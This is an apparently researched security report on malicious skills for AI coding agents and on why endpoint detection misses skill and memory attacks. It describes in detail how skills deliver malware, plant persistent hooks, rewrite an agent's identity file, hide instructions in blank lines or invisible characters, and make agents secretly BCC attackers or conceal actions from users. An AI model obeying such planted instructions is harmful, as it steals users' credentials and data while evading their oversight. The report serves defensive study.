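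Inflating a skill's download count makes it more impressive to people. *OpenClaw Skill Marketplace Emerges as Active Malware Vector* (Gooding, 2026) describes a demonstration by the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly, who published a skill with a backdoor and artificially raised its download count. Within hours, developers were running his commands on their machines.

### What a skill can reach

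Once the agent follows a skill, the skill's author can use whatever access the agent has. According to Snyk (2026), which sells security software and offers a free scanner for skills, on OpenClaw this includes the command line, the user's files, credentials in settings files and environment variables, messaging accounts such as email, Slack and WhatsApp, and the agent's memory.

The joinery firm's bookkeeper from the previous section might install a skill for formatting invoices. The job requires no access to email or payments, but the agent has both, and the skill's text enters the same context window as the bookkeeper's requests. If the text includes a step that forwards old invoices to an outside address, the agent can carry it out with the email tool it already has. The operating system cannot give the skill narrower rights than the agent, because the skill does not run as a separate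 process.

Administrators can set a list that limits which skills an agent sees. OpenClaw's *Skills* documentation warns that this list does not restrict the agent's use of the shell, and recommends sandboxing, a separate operating-system account and separate credentials for each resource. When a skill needs an API key, OpenClaw can place the key in the host process for one turn only and keep it out of the sandbox. The time limit reduces exposure, but a second, malicious skill active in the same turn may still be able to read the key.

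### What ClawHub asks of publishers

In early February 2026, anyone with a SKILL.md file and a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill on the ClawHub marketplace. Snyk found no code signing, no security review and no sandbox by default. Gooding dates the first major change to 7 February, when OpenClaw announced that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal would check every skill. OpenClaw still listed the minimum account age after ClawHub began showing scan results.

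The current requirement is vaguer. OpenClaw's *ClawHub*, an overview of the registry, says a GitHub account must be "old enough to pass the upload gate" but gives no number of days. ClawHub is stricter about new releases. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, each release stays out of search and cannot be installed until it passes automated checks. If the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or run out of time, ClawHub does not publish the release. A later section covers how much these checks catch.

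ClawHub also rejects "official", "verified", "trusted" and similar words as topic labels. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* prohibits impersonation, inflated download counts, obfuscated installation commands and hidden requirements for secrets. Users can report violations, and OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes penalties up to a ban. Strangers can still publish, and the documentation describes no human review before an ordinary release.

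These rules cover only one source of skills. OpenClaw's install command also accepts skills from skills.sh, a Git repository or a folder on the user's computer. For those, an administrator can configure a local program that must approve each installation, and OpenClaw blocks the installation if that program returns no valid response.

### Routes to harm

The most familiar kind of malicious skill contains its own malware. Guo and colleagues compare a package from PyPI, the main registry for Python code, with a skill named math-calculator. Both contain a reverse shell, a program that connects to the attacker's server and lets the attacker run commands on the victim's machine. The code is functionally identical except for the server's address. It is in the package's installation script and in a script that the skill has the agent run when asked to calculate something.

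More often, the malware is hosted elsewhere and the skill contains only a setup step that fetches it. The prerequisites section of a skill named google-workspace directed the agent to get a helper program from an outside address. Of the 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected from public sources, 607 used a false prerequisite of this kind. The text may address the user as well as the agent. Gooding, writing for Socket, which sells protection against malicious packages, describes a skill named Yahoo Finance that directed Windows users to a password-protected archive containing a trojan. On macOS, it led to a script that downloaded a variant of Atomic Stealer, which steals passwords.

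The Yahoo Finance skill passed basic file checks because the harmful program was not in its folder. The program was in a password-protected archive, which automated scanners could not look inside. VirusTotal described the workflow itself as the malware.

A skill's instructions can do harm without any malicious program, because the agent already has tools for reading, sending and deleting files. One skill in Guo and colleagues' collection, which claimed to build mobile apps, began with a mandatory policy that limited the agent to one fixed reply, forbade explanations and told it to do everything through the command line. A user watching the conversation would have seen very little of what the agent was doing.

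Attacks written only in text are less reliable than malicious code. To build their benchmark, Guo and colleagues had a language model generate 3,757 skills and ran each one with OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, in a sandbox that recorded its actions. The language model had up to three chances to repair a skill that failed. Of the skills with the attack in code, 94.5% passed this test, compared with 75.8% of those with the attack in text alone. The 75.8% figure overstates how often the text worked, because it includes cases where the agent recognised the malicious instruction and refused.

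Attackers can also split an attack between text and code. The skill's instructions tell the agent to download or prepare a file, which a script in the skill then uses, so neither half has to look fully malicious. These skills passed in 91.9% of cases. Among attacks in text alone, skills whose entire stated purpose disguised the attack passed in 89.7% of cases, while those that hid instructions in comments or invisible characters passed in 62.5%. Hiding an instruction makes it harder for a person to notice, but apparently also makes the agent less likely to follow it.

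A skill that is harmless at installation may become harmful later. The publisher, or someone who has taken over the account, can release a malicious new version, and users receive it when they update. On ClawHub the new version has to pass automated checks, but an attacker can avoid releasing a new version by keeping some of the skill's instructions on an outside server. Snyk found that 2.9% of ClawHub skills fetched outside content while running and acted on it. Many of their authors may have had good reasons, but whoever controls the server can change what the agent does without changing any of the skill's files.

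Even a skill written by an honest author can let an attacker take control of an agent. Snyk classified 17.7% of ClawHub skills as bringing in third-party content, such as web pages or forum posts. An attacker can hide instructions in that content for a legitimate skill to retrieve, which is ordinary prompt injection delivered through the skill.

Impersonation helps with all of these methods by getting the skill installed. In a public dataset of 157 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues examined, 86 came from one upload that imitated brands such as Spotify, DocuSign and LinkedIn. Other attackers use slightly misspelled names, such as clawhud, a skill that Snyk found on ClawHub.

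An installed skill may also take the place of a genuine one. OpenClaw installs ClawHub skills in the agent's workspace by default, and workspace skills take precedence over bundled skills. If a downloaded skill has the same name as a bundled one, the agent gets the downloaded version. OpenClaw reports a warning when this happens, but someone has to read it for it to help. Including the publisher's name in the install command reduces the confusion if the user knows which publisher is genuine.

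### From a skill to lasting control

A skill's instructions normally affect an agent only when the agent uses the skill. Two cases in MalSkillBench show how an attacker can get around this limit by having the skill change something that loads in every session.

The first is a skill named project-init. Its setup script adds a hook to Claude Code's settings file. Whenever a new session starts, the hook downloads and runs code from the attacker, even if the user never invokes the skill again. Malware usually survives a restart by adding itself to the operating system's startup programs or scheduled tasks. This hook is in the agent's own configuration, and Claude Code runs it as a normal part of starting up.

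In the second case, two skills, moltbookagent and publish-dist, target the agent's identity. Their SKILL.md files describe the agent as an independent being that should expand and evolve. A helper script then searches the agent's prompt for the sentence stating its purpose and replaces it with one about serving the attacker's project. The script also adds goals, including collecting other agents' system prompts and spreading the project to them. OpenClaw keeps this kind of identity text in SOUL.md, so a change saved there would return in every session, like the poisoned memories in the previous section.

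These cases show what the skills were built to do, but Guo and colleagues do not report how many users were affected. They found only 12 skills among the 703 that aimed at the agent's goals, identity or instructions in this way. But such an attack requires no new technique. A script that can edit the user's files can edit a settings file or SOUL.md, and a skill without scripts can include the edit as a step for the agent.

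Deleting the skill's folder would undo neither change. The hook stays in the settings file and the new purpose stays in the agent's prompt, where nothing needs to refer to the skill they came from. Other traces can remain too:

- The body of SKILL.md stays in any conversation that has already loaded it, until the harness compacts the text or the session ends.
- On shared OpenClaw installations, a session keeps the version of a library skill that it selected, even after someone removes the skill from the library.
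- An agent that writes its own skills may have saved steps from the malicious one as a procedure. OpenClaw keeps these in a separate folder from downloaded skills.

Snyk therefore advises people who have installed a suspicious skill to check SOUL.md and MEMORY.md for changes and to replace any credentials the skill could have read. The project-init case is a reason to check the agent's hooks as well.

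### How skills compare with npm and PyPI packages

Developers have dealt with malicious packages on npm and PyPI for years, and much of that experience carries over.

| | npm or PyPI package | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Who can publish | Anyone with an account | Anyone with an account; ClawHub sets a minimum age for it |
| What it contains | Code and its documentation | Instructions for the agent, sometimes with code |
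| Who selects it | A developer, or another package that depends on it | The user installs it; the model usually decides when to use it |
| When it acts | Usually at installation or when a program loads it | While the agent works on a matching task |
| What it can reach | Whatever the user's account can reach | The same, plus the agent's tools and connected services |
| Misleading names | Common | Common |
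| Later changes | A new version, or code fetched from elsewhere | The same, plus instructions fetched from elsewhere |
| What deletion leaves behind | Any changes made outside its own folder | The same, plus text in open conversations |

An npm installation script normally runs with all the user's permissions, which is how the package in Cisco's demonstration could overwrite Claude Code's memory files. Snyk therefore overstates the difference between skills and traditional packages when it describes packages as running in isolated contexts. A skill can do more than a package mainly because it can use the services that the agent is logged in to, and because the model can act on written requests.

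Timing is a more important difference. A malicious package usually acts during installation, when there is no other work to account for its actions, whereas a malicious skill acts in the middle of a job, and its author can describe each step as part of that job. In examples from Guo and colleagues, reading credentials is described as setting up a login, and collecting files as gathering context. A legitimate skill might well do the same things, so a user or scanner can judge the action only by checking whether the task needs it.

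ClawHub has adopted some protections from package registries, though unevenly. Besides skills, it distributes plugins, which are code packages that extend OpenClaw itself. A plugin's name can include its publisher's name, as on npm, and ClawHub rejects the upload if that name does not match the publisher. Plugin publishers can also tie releases to a particular GitHub repository and workflow, so they do not need to store a long-lived password there. OpenClaw describes tying releases to GitHub only for packages, not for skills.

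GitLab's *GHSA-3vvq-q2qc-7rmp* (2026), a security advisory from April, records that OpenClaw could install plugin archives from ClawHub without enforcing an integrity check. OpenClaw now compares archives in its newer plugin format with a hash from the registry. For skills, it has a command to verify an installed version with ClawHub. Comparing hashes can reveal that someone altered a file in transit, but it can't detect a skill that was malicious when its author uploaded it.

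Guo and colleagues argue that attacks on an agent's sessions, identity and goals have no counterpart in package malware. Cisco's npm package is a counterexample, since it changed both memory files and hooks. An attacker using a package has to include code that finds and edits those files, whereas an attacker using a skill can include instructions for the agent to edit them with its usual editing tool.

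## How common are malicious skills, and what have they done?

Attackers were publishing malicious skills in bulk by the start of February 2026, less than four months after Claude Code first supported skills. Security companies and academic teams have since reported shares ranging from about one skill in 600 to almost one in five. The figures differ mostly because the teams counted different things.

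### Two campaigns

ClawHavoc, on OpenClaw's marketplace ClawHub, was the first campaign to attract wide notice. In early 2026 Koi Security, which sells protection against malicious software add-ons, examined 2,857 ClawHub skills and reported 341 as malicious, most of them from this campaign. ClawHavoc used the false prerequisite described in the previous section, in which the helper program that a skill requires is malware. The Yahoo Finance skill dates from the same weeks. In a post of 2 February, VirusTotal (2026) traced 314 skills to a single publisher and judged them all malicious.

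ClawHub then added several layers of automated checks. Tencent, which has its own skill scanner, judged in *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (April 2026) that these checks can stop attacks like ClawHavoc, where the malicious commands are written openly in the skill's text. A later section covers how well such checks do against subtler attacks.

By August 2026 some attackers had started waiting before they added malicious code to their skills. Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents, uncovered one such campaign on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, the attackers copied existing skills, published the copies, and later added code that steals credentials. Anyone who inspected a copy before the change would have seen an ordinary skill. Zenity found dozens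 of dangerous variants with millions of installs in total, including one family with 1.7 million downloads. Vercel and Microsoft removed the malicious skills from their services, but users still have to delete the copies on their own machines.

### How researchers counted

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, started with 98,380 skills, which they crawled in January 2026 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com. The researchers defined a malicious skill as one that does something harmful, such as stealing credentials or manipulating the agent, and whose design shows intent. Careless mistakes did not count. They narrowed the collection in three steps:

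1. Pattern-matching rules and a language model searched the text and scripts of every skill for 14 suspicious patterns, such as reading passwords or downloading code. They found at least one in 4,287 skills.
2. The researchers ran each of these skills in an isolated container for up to 60 seconds, with fake credentials as bait, and recorded its files, processes and network traffic. This left 762 skills that did something suspicious.
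3. Two researchers independently reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious.

Most of the 605 skills rejected in the last step were legitimate tools, such as password managers and programs for testing a company's defences, that do alarming things for good reasons. The registries later removed all 157 confirmed skills, which is some evidence that the labels were right.

Liu and colleagues call 157 a lower bound. In a follow-up, they reread a tenth of the 4,130 suspicious skills that they had not confirmed as malicious, and found that 1.9% were real attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. If the rest are similar, the sandbox missed about 80 attacks, and the malicious share of the whole collection rises from 0.16% to 0.24%. A further 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that never fired during the 60-second sandbox run. The researchers do not claim that these triggers are harmful,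 but if they all were, the share would exceed 4%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on skills that nobody has fully examined. The 94,093 skills that matched no pattern never went into the sandbox.

Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, analysed all 3,984 skills that ClawHub had hosted up to 3 February 2026. They work at Snyk, which offers the scanner they used. The scanner reported at least one critical problem in 534 skills (13.4%). The team confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand, but did not have time to review everything the scanner had flagged.

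Two larger counts were not checked by a comparable review. The security company Antiy found 1,184 malicious skills over ClawHub's whole history, a figure that Guo and colleagues cite as the size of a single coordinated campaign. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) reports that the service's automated analysis classed 6,637 of 35,878 submitted skills as malicious.

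| Source | Sample | Date | Method | Malicious skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills listed on skills.rest and skillsmp.com | January 2026 | Pattern search, sandbox run, two human reviewers | 157 | 0.16% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 skills ever hosted on ClawHub | 3 February 2026 | Automated scan, then human review of some flagged skills | 76 | 1.9% |
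| Koi Security | 2,857 ClawHub skills | Early 2026 | Audit of the registry | 341 | 11.9% |
| Antiy | ClawHub's whole history | 2026 | Investigation of a campaign | 1,184 | – |
| VirusTotal | 35,878 skills submitted for scanning | October 2026 | Automated analysis | 6,637 | 18.5% |

### Why the shares differ so much

The biggest mistake a reader can make with these figures is to treat a flagged skill as a confirmed malicious one. Liu and colleagues first flagged 4.4% of the skills in their collection as suspicious, 27 times as many as they went on to confirm as malicious. Larger published percentages also count flagged skills. *Agent Skills in the Wild*, the study of the December 2025 crawl described earlier, found potentially risky patterns in 26.1% of skills, and Cisco's scanner gave its most severe rating to 10.7%. A skill can be flagged because it handles a password carelessly, or simply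 because it needs one.

Koi Security and Snyk examined the same registry at about the same time, but their results differ by a factor of six. The most likely explanation is that Snyk's 76 is a partial count. Its scanner raised critical warnings about another 458 skills, more than enough to include the rest of Koi's 341. The two companies may also have defined "malicious" differently. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include moltbookagent and publish-dist among their 76 but note that neither performs a malicious action as such. Guo and colleagues treat the same two skills as clear examples of an attack on an agent's identity.

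Counts of malicious skills also depend on whether they include skills that have since been removed. When Beurer-Kellner and colleagues published their results, 8 of their 76 malicious skills were still on ClawHub. A snapshot taken that day could have found only those 8, while a historical count would include all 76. Antiy's total is high partly because it is a historical count. Historical counts are the right measure of how much attackers have uploaded, but someone deciding whether to install a skill today needs a snapshot, and snapshots go out of date quickly. The site skillsmp.com now lists over 1.6 million skills, compared with the 73,193 that Liu and colleagues collected from it.

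A single publisher on skillsmp.com made 85 of the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious, or 54.1%. With those skills included, the malicious share on skillsmp.com was 0.19%, more than twice the 0.08% on skills.rest. Without them it was 0.07%, so one attacker accounts for the apparent difference between the two registries. The 703 real-world skills that Guo and colleagues collected also came mostly from a few publishers. Two accounts published 569 of them, and the other 48 published 134, an average of fewer than three each. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues count different versions of a skill once, but count it again if an attacker republishes it under another name or account.

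A large campaign also raises the percentage of malicious skills more in a small registry. ClawHub had only a few thousand skills in early February, so 341 malicious uploads made up about an eighth of it. It now lists more than 64,000 skills, and the same 341 would be about 0.5% of them.

VirusTotal's 18.5% is the highest share in the table and the least useful as an estimate of risk. VirusTotal analyses what people send it, and people have more reason to send files they distrust. Also, some of the skills it classes as malicious are demonstrations. One makes the agent open the calculator program, a traditional, harmless way to show that an attack works, and its metadata names Snyk's research lab as the author. Two others fetch their script from the user's own computer, which suggests somebody was still testing them.

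Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), from NVIDIA and the OpenClaw Foundation, which operates ClawHub, released a dataset of 67,453 ClawHub skills. It contains the latest public version of each skill, the registry's verdict on it, and the evidence from three kinds of scanner. They say explicitly that the dataset is for studying scanners and is not an estimate of how common malicious skills are.

The best estimate seems to be that a skill picked at random from a large index in January 2026 had a roughly one in 400 to one in 600 chance of being malicious. This may be too low, mainly because of the unexamined triggers. The chance was far higher on ClawHub in the first days of February. People don't install skills at random, though. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical problems in the 100 most used skills on skills.sh, but six months later Zenity found a malicious family with 1.7 million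 downloads on the same registry, which weakens the case for sticking to popular skills.

### Mostly ordinary theft

Guo and colleagues sorted their 703 skills by purpose. Of these, 609 deliver malware, usually through false prerequisites. Another 33 steal credentials directly, 18 send files or other data to the attacker, 15 try to gain higher privileges on the machine, and 7 download and run code. Malicious npm and PyPI packages have done all of this for years, and attackers are mostly reusing methods that already worked there.

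Much of the collection targets cryptocurrency, with 247 skills aimed at wallets, the recovery phrases that unlock them, or particular currencies such as Ethereum. More than half of these skills collect keys or credentials. One account published 78% of them.

The collection probably makes attackers look more alike than they are. Guo and colleagues started with skills that security companies had already reported, then searched for others from the same accounts or on similar topics. This method works well for finding the rest of a known campaign, but it can easily miss a lone attacker nobody has noticed.

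Liu and colleagues started from whole registries, so their smaller set does not have this bias, and theft dominates there too. They distinguish two main types of malicious skill. Data thieves download and run outside code, usually to collect passwords and keys, without overriding the agent's own rules. Agent hijackers override those rules to control what the agent does, without downloading anything. The researchers found 110 data thieves, 16 agent hijackers, 8 skills that combined both methods and 23 that used neither.

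The prolific publisher on skillsmp.com steals data through 85 skills that imitate 85 brands from 15 industries, including finance and healthcare. The skills share 26 identical lines of text, which assure users that their credentials stay under their own control, while the setup step installs software from the attacker's server. The attacker tailored the visible parts to each brand and reused the rest. This makes the skills easy to produce, but also easy to catch as a group once somebody has found one.

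This factory also affects the division into two types. Liu and colleagues report that skills using one method tend not to use the other, with an odds ratio of 0.11, where 1 would mean no association. But their test treats the factory's 85 near-identical skills as independent decisions. If none of those skills override the agent's rules, removing them brings the ratio to about 0.4, based on only 72 skills. That still indicates a tendency to use one method or the other, but a much weaker one than reported.

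The agent hijackers are few, but they let an attacker do harm without any malware. One email skill has the agent BCC the attacker on every message with more than one recipient, without asking the user first or mentioning it afterwards. A Slack skill forbids the agent to use its usual tool for asking the user questions. A third skill is presented as a safety aid that makes the agent more truthful, and uses that pretext to impose rules that the user supposedly cannot switch off.

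Six more skills attack the software around the model. One routes all of Claude Code's model calls through the attacker's server, so the attacker can read every prompt and any code it contains. Another uses hooks to watch each tool call, send the results to an outside server and copy the agent's memory when the session ends. A third is a nearly exact copy of a legitimate skill for making presentations, with three added lines that have the agent run a supposed backup script that uploads the user's files.

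### Malicious skills without malicious code

In February, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found malicious code patterns in all 76 of their confirmed cases and prompt injection in 91%. VirusTotal's results from October look different at first. Of the 6,637 skills it classed as malicious, 62% contained no malicious code and carried the attack in their written instructions.

These numbers can't establish that attackers moved from code to text in the intervening months, though they may have done so, perhaps because scanners had begun to catch malicious code. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues chose the skills they reviewed from those their scanner had flagged, so naturally the confirmed cases set off its detectors. The categories also overlap. If a skill's text directs the agent to download a trojan, one analyst could correctly record it as an attack written in text and another as malware delivery.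 Liu and colleagues found that 84.2% of the harmful elements in their 157 skills were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% were in scripts, even though most of those skills were built to run an attacker's code.

The effects of these instructions vary more than those of the malware. VirusTotal describes a skill for looking up World Health Organization statistics that makes the agent report zero malaria cases in Nigeria, regardless of the real data. A sales skill sends a copy of every outgoing email, along with the user's research spreadsheet, to an outside address. Four skills that supposedly help connect to online services send the user's keys to a server instead. Another 14 contain a working manual that ends with a line registering the agent with an outside hub. None of these attacks needs a malicious program, because agents already report numbers, send emails and contact websites in normal use.

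Most of the malicious skills do not hide the harmful part, though the wording may make it look routine. VirusTotal found concealed instructions in 90 of the 6,637, or 1.4%. In 56 of these, the instruction came after a long run of blank lines, in one case 825, so that a reader would think the file had ended. Another 28 used comments that GitHub and marketplace pages do not display, and 6 used invisible characters. The true number is probably higher, because VirusTotal counted a skill only when the concealed text was the part its software had flagged. Even so, someone who knows what to look for could detect most of the attacks in this sample by reading the raw files before installing a skill.

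Liu and colleagues looked for a broader kind of concealment and found much more of it. Of their 157 skills, 115 did something that a reader could not have guessed from the public description, most often contacting an undocumented server. Only 15 skills scrambled their code to make it unreadable, so these attackers relied far more on leaving behavior out of the description than on disguising the code.

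Some skills also write to the agent's memory, combining the two routes that previous sections covered separately. In early February, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) described skills that change how an agent behaves the next time it starts. The October post has more examples, including a skill that tells the agent to record in MEMORY.md that it has unread replies on a social site for agents. This note gives the agent a reason to return to the site in later sessions, even after the user has deleted the skill.

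A second example is a skill that claims to check an agent's memory files for invisible characters but contains 888 of them. They spell out an instruction to store a permanent rule in memory that makes the agent end every reply with an advertisement for the attack's author. This is little more than a nuisance, but the same method could store a rule that does real damage. VirusTotal gives no total for skills that tamper with memory, because legitimate skills refer to the same files and simple rules could not reliably distinguish them from malicious ones. These data therefore don't show how common memory poisoning through skills is.

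An analyst who examines only the first stage of an attack can also mistake it for a harmless experiment. ESET, which sells endpoint protection, notes in *security in ai agent platforms* that a skill's malicious purpose may appear only after two, three or more stages. It describes a group of supposed debugging helpers that tried to open remote-control connections inside the local network. Those connections alone looked like somebody's laboratory test, but the skills also downloaded scripts that led to the installation of a cryptocurrency miner and the theft of SSH keys, which give access to other computers.

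### What downloads reveal about victims

The counts in the table show that malicious skills were available and what those skills would do, but not how many people they harmed. Measuring that would require evidence from the machines that ran the skills or from the servers that received the stolen data.

Download figures count requests for a file, so they can overstate the number of victims. TechRadar's headline refers to more victims than ever, but the figure it gives is 1.7 million downloads of one family. That total may include repeat installations, automated systems that fetch a skill each time they run, and researchers collecting samples. In the Zenity case, the attackers added the malicious code after publishing the copies, so some people downloaded a harmless version and were exposed only if they later updated it.

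Even a real installation causes harm only if the agent chooses the skill for a task and follows the harmful part, and the malware can run on that operating system. On the other hand, a single installation on a company's shared server could expose many people's credentials. The download count could therefore overstate or understate the number of victims, although it would be surprising if a family with 1.7 million downloads had none.

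Attackers can also inflate download counts, so Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that popularity is not a reliable sign that a skill is safe. They saw numerous malicious skills with substantial download counts before the skills were removed. Jamieson O'Reilly's demonstration, described in the previous section, showed why an attacker would inflate the count.

The security company AIR made a test skill look popular without faking any numbers, according to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*. AIR wrote the skill and submitted it to a marketplace repository that contained 156 skills and had about 36,000 stars on GitHub. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, and it then appeared with all the stars people had given the repository before it was added. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers, and it reportedly reached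 26,000 agents.

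## Why does endpoint detection miss memory and skills?

A company laptop that loads a poisoned memory or a malicious skill usually has an EDR sensor running on it, but the sensor misses much of the attack for two reasons. It never receives some of the relevant data, such as the text that the model read before it asked for a command. It does receive other data, such as the command itself, but this looks like the agent's ordinary work, and a rule that caught the harmful cases would also flag many harmless ones. Companies therefore need both a new source of data and a better way to judge the data they already collect.

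Both problems apply to the standard sensor. In 2026, vendors began selling add-on modules that read some of the missing text. A later section covers these modules.

### Text files and known malware

A common explanation is that EDR looks for malicious programs, while a skill or a memory entry is a text file. The Yahoo Finance skill described earlier fits this explanation well. None of VirusTotal's antivirus engines flagged the skill's package, where the attack was still text, but 16 of them flagged the macOS program that its setup steps led to.

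*Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes a skill file without any such program. The file contained instructions for the agent to send API keys and settings files to an outside address, described as maintenance. Nearly two months later, no engine had flagged it. A few engines did flag another skill, which contained open instructions for gaining higher privileges on Windows and stealing credentials, so the engines don't ignore text altogether. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra both work for Google, which owns VirusTotal and sells the language-model analysis they recommend instead. They also chose their examples, so the results don't provide a detection rate. The results come from file scanners, so they don't show what a full EDR product would do once an agent acted on the text.

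The lack of a known-bad hash explains less than it seems to, because a vendor can hash a text file like any other and block it as soon as someone reports it. A signature could also have matched the 26 identical lines in the 85 brand-imitating skills described earlier. Matching becomes harder when the wording changes. An attacker who alters a program has to make sure it still runs, but almost any paraphrase of an instruction will work if the model can interpret it. Poisoned memories are the hardest to match because the agent often writes the entry in its own words, so two victims of the same attack may have entries with no phrase in common.

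Even a scanner that understood every sentence would sometimes lack the facts to judge a file. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found two settings files that make Claude Code send its requests to an unknown third party instead of Anthropic. The files are technically valid, and a company that runs its own gateway to a model would use the same kind of setting. Whether such a file is malicious depends on who controls the address that receives the requests. A scanner would also lack the facts to recognize the false bank account in the bookkeeper's memory.

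### Instructions that a model carries out

If EDR misses malware on disk, it normally has another chance to detect it when the malware runs. A Word macro may look harmless as a file, but it eventually starts PowerShell, and the operating system reports a new process.

A planted line in MEMORY.md produces no equivalent event. The model usually runs on the provider's servers, so the line takes effect there, as one of many influences on the next output. A sensor on the laptop can at most record that the harness read a file and exchanged encrypted data with the provider, both of which happen in every session. Running the model locally would remove the connection to the provider, but the sensor would still record only a busy process.

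*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) treats such attacks as a separate class of malware. It defines promptware as a family of prompts engineered to behave like malware by exploiting an application's language model and permissions. The prompts may be text, images or audio. The paper distinguishes promptware from older injection attacks by the component that carries out the attacker's instructions. That component is the database engine in SQL injection, the operating system's shell in command injection, and the inference engine (the software that runs the model) in promptware. The definition leaves out ordinary software exploits against AI applications, such as those that corrupt a program's memory, because the model plays no part in them.

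Promptware is also less predictable than the older attacks. A database runs the same injected command the same way each time, but a model may follow an instruction in one session and ignore it in the next. If an analyst reruns a suspicious skill and nothing happens, that is therefore weaker evidence that the skill is safe than it would be for an ordinary program.

Brodt and colleagues divide an attack into seven stages:

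1. The attacker gets instructions into the context window.
2. The instructions overcome the model's refusals, if it would otherwise refuse.
3. The agent explores what it can reach.
4. The instructions persist in memory or in documents that the agent retrieves.
5. The attacker sends further orders.
6. The attack spreads to other applications or users.
7. The agent carries out the final aim, such as theft or an unauthorised payment.

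Attackers can skip or merge stages. In a conventional attack, reconnaissance comes before the break-in, but here the prompt directs the agent to do it afterwards. Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 studies and incidents. In their abstract, they count at least 21 attacks that covered four or more stages, but in their introduction they give the number as fifteen. Much of this material is research, so it shows what attackers could do more than what they have done.

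An endpoint sensor can detect the least in the early stages of an attack, which take place largely in prompts and stored text. Later stages are more likely to involve a new connection or a command, which produces events. But if the agent spreads the attack by sending an email through a connected service, the sensor may record only another encrypted connection.

### Three places to watch a tool call

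In August 2026, Holmwood measured how much Windows reveals about an agent, using Claude Code. His employer, Origin, sells endpoint protection for agents. He recorded Claude Code's tool calls in three places at once. A proxy decrypted the traffic between the harness and Anthropic's servers, a local program received the log that Claude Code can produce about its own work, and the Windows kernel logger recorded process events.

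In the control run, he asked Claude Code to write a short text to a file. This took one tool call, which appeared in all three records.

| Where Holmwood looked | What the record contained | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Decrypted network traffic | The model's request, with the tool, its arguments and a call identifier, and the result sent back | What the command did on the machine |
| Harness log | The tool, arguments and call identifier, whether the call succeeded, how long it took and the size of the result | The command's output and the extra code that the harness added to the command |
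| Windows process events | The start of PowerShell and of the command prompt, with their full command lines and parent processes | The call identifier and the user's request |

The kernel logger covers the whole machine, so these two process starts were among about 900 process events in a session with a single tool call. They were easy to find only because Holmwood had put a unique marker in the command. The network traffic and the harness log share a call identifier, so they can be matched exactly, but the kernel event lacks this identifier because Windows has no record that a language model requested the process. Without a marker, an investigator has to match the kernel event to the other records by time and command text.

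Even the text of a command may differ between the harness log and the kernel event. The model's command was one line, but Claude Code placed it inside a longer PowerShell script that also set the text encoding and wrote the current folder to a temporary file. The harness log contained the one-line command, and the kernel event contained the full script.

In a later run, the kernel logger recorded 27 programs that Claude Code had started and that appeared in neither of the other records. Holmwood had deliberately triggered one of them. The harness had started the other 26 on its own, including git commands, registry queries and a check for other editors and agents on the machine. Process lineage correctly traced all 27 to Claude Code. But because the harness can start programs on its own, lineage alone doesn't show that the model requested a particular program.

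Holmwood did not capture file reads. Windows can report them, but they far outnumber process events, and the logger he used needs an extra setting to record file names. The experiment therefore shows why someone building a sensor might be reluctant to collect the events that would reveal memory loading, but it doesn't show that memory loading is invisible to Windows.

In Elastic's *13 million tool calls*, coding agents read files about four times as often as they ran shell commands. Elastic, which sells EDR, used hooks to log the agents on its own employees' computers from May 2026. The harness can read a file within its own process, without starting another program, so a record of process events alone would leave out most of what these agents did. It would also miss an agent opening a poisoned memory file or the body of a malicious skill.

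### Two sessions with the same events

Recording more file events would still not show why an agent did something. Suppose a developer works on a program in a private repository and publishes finished releases to a public one on GitHub. In session A, the developer asks the agent to fix a rounding error and publish the result. In session B, the developer asks it only to fix the same rounding error, but an attacker has planted a line in the agent's memory saying that this project publishes every fix immediately. The agent performs the same steps in both sessions, and in session B it exposes unreleased code to the public, including the attacker.

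| Record | Session A: the developer asked | Session B: the memory was poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's request | Fix the rounding error and publish it | Fix the rounding error |
| Memory in the prompt | Project notes | The same notes and the planted line |
| Operating system: processes | The harness starts a shell, which runs the tests and then git | The same |
| Operating system: files | The harness reads the memory file and edits one source file | The same |
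| Operating system: network | Encrypted connections to the model provider and GitHub | The same |
| Harness log | Two file operations and two shell commands, all successful | The same, except for the request if the log includes prompts |
| Network traffic without decryption | The two destinations and the amount of data | The same, apart from a few bytes |
| Decrypted model traffic | The request, the notes and the tool calls | The shorter request, the notes with the planted line, and the same tool calls |

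When an agent uploads source code to GitHub without being asked, the operating system's events match those of a requested upload in every respect that a rule could use. Git is a legitimate program, GitHub is a normal destination for source code, and the developer's own credentials authorise the upload. The sensor records the harmful upload completely, but it doesn't record whether anyone asked for it.

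Two of the records could supply that fact. Claude Code has a setting that adds user prompts to its log, and Holmwood turned it on, so an analyst could notice that the developer in session B never asked to publish anything. Many companies will not have this information, because prompts are sensitive. Elastic deliberately left prompts and model responses out of its own logs, and acknowledges that the agent's intent "stays out of frame" as a result.

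Prompts also help only when the action goes beyond the request. The bookkeeper in the earlier example asked the agent to pay Northgate's invoice, and it paid an invoice, so someone comparing the request with the payment would find nothing wrong. The false account number would appear in the decrypted traffic as part of the retrieved memory, but with no sign of where it came from. The planted line about publishing every fix would likewise look like a project rule, so an investigator needs the history of such text as well as the text itself.

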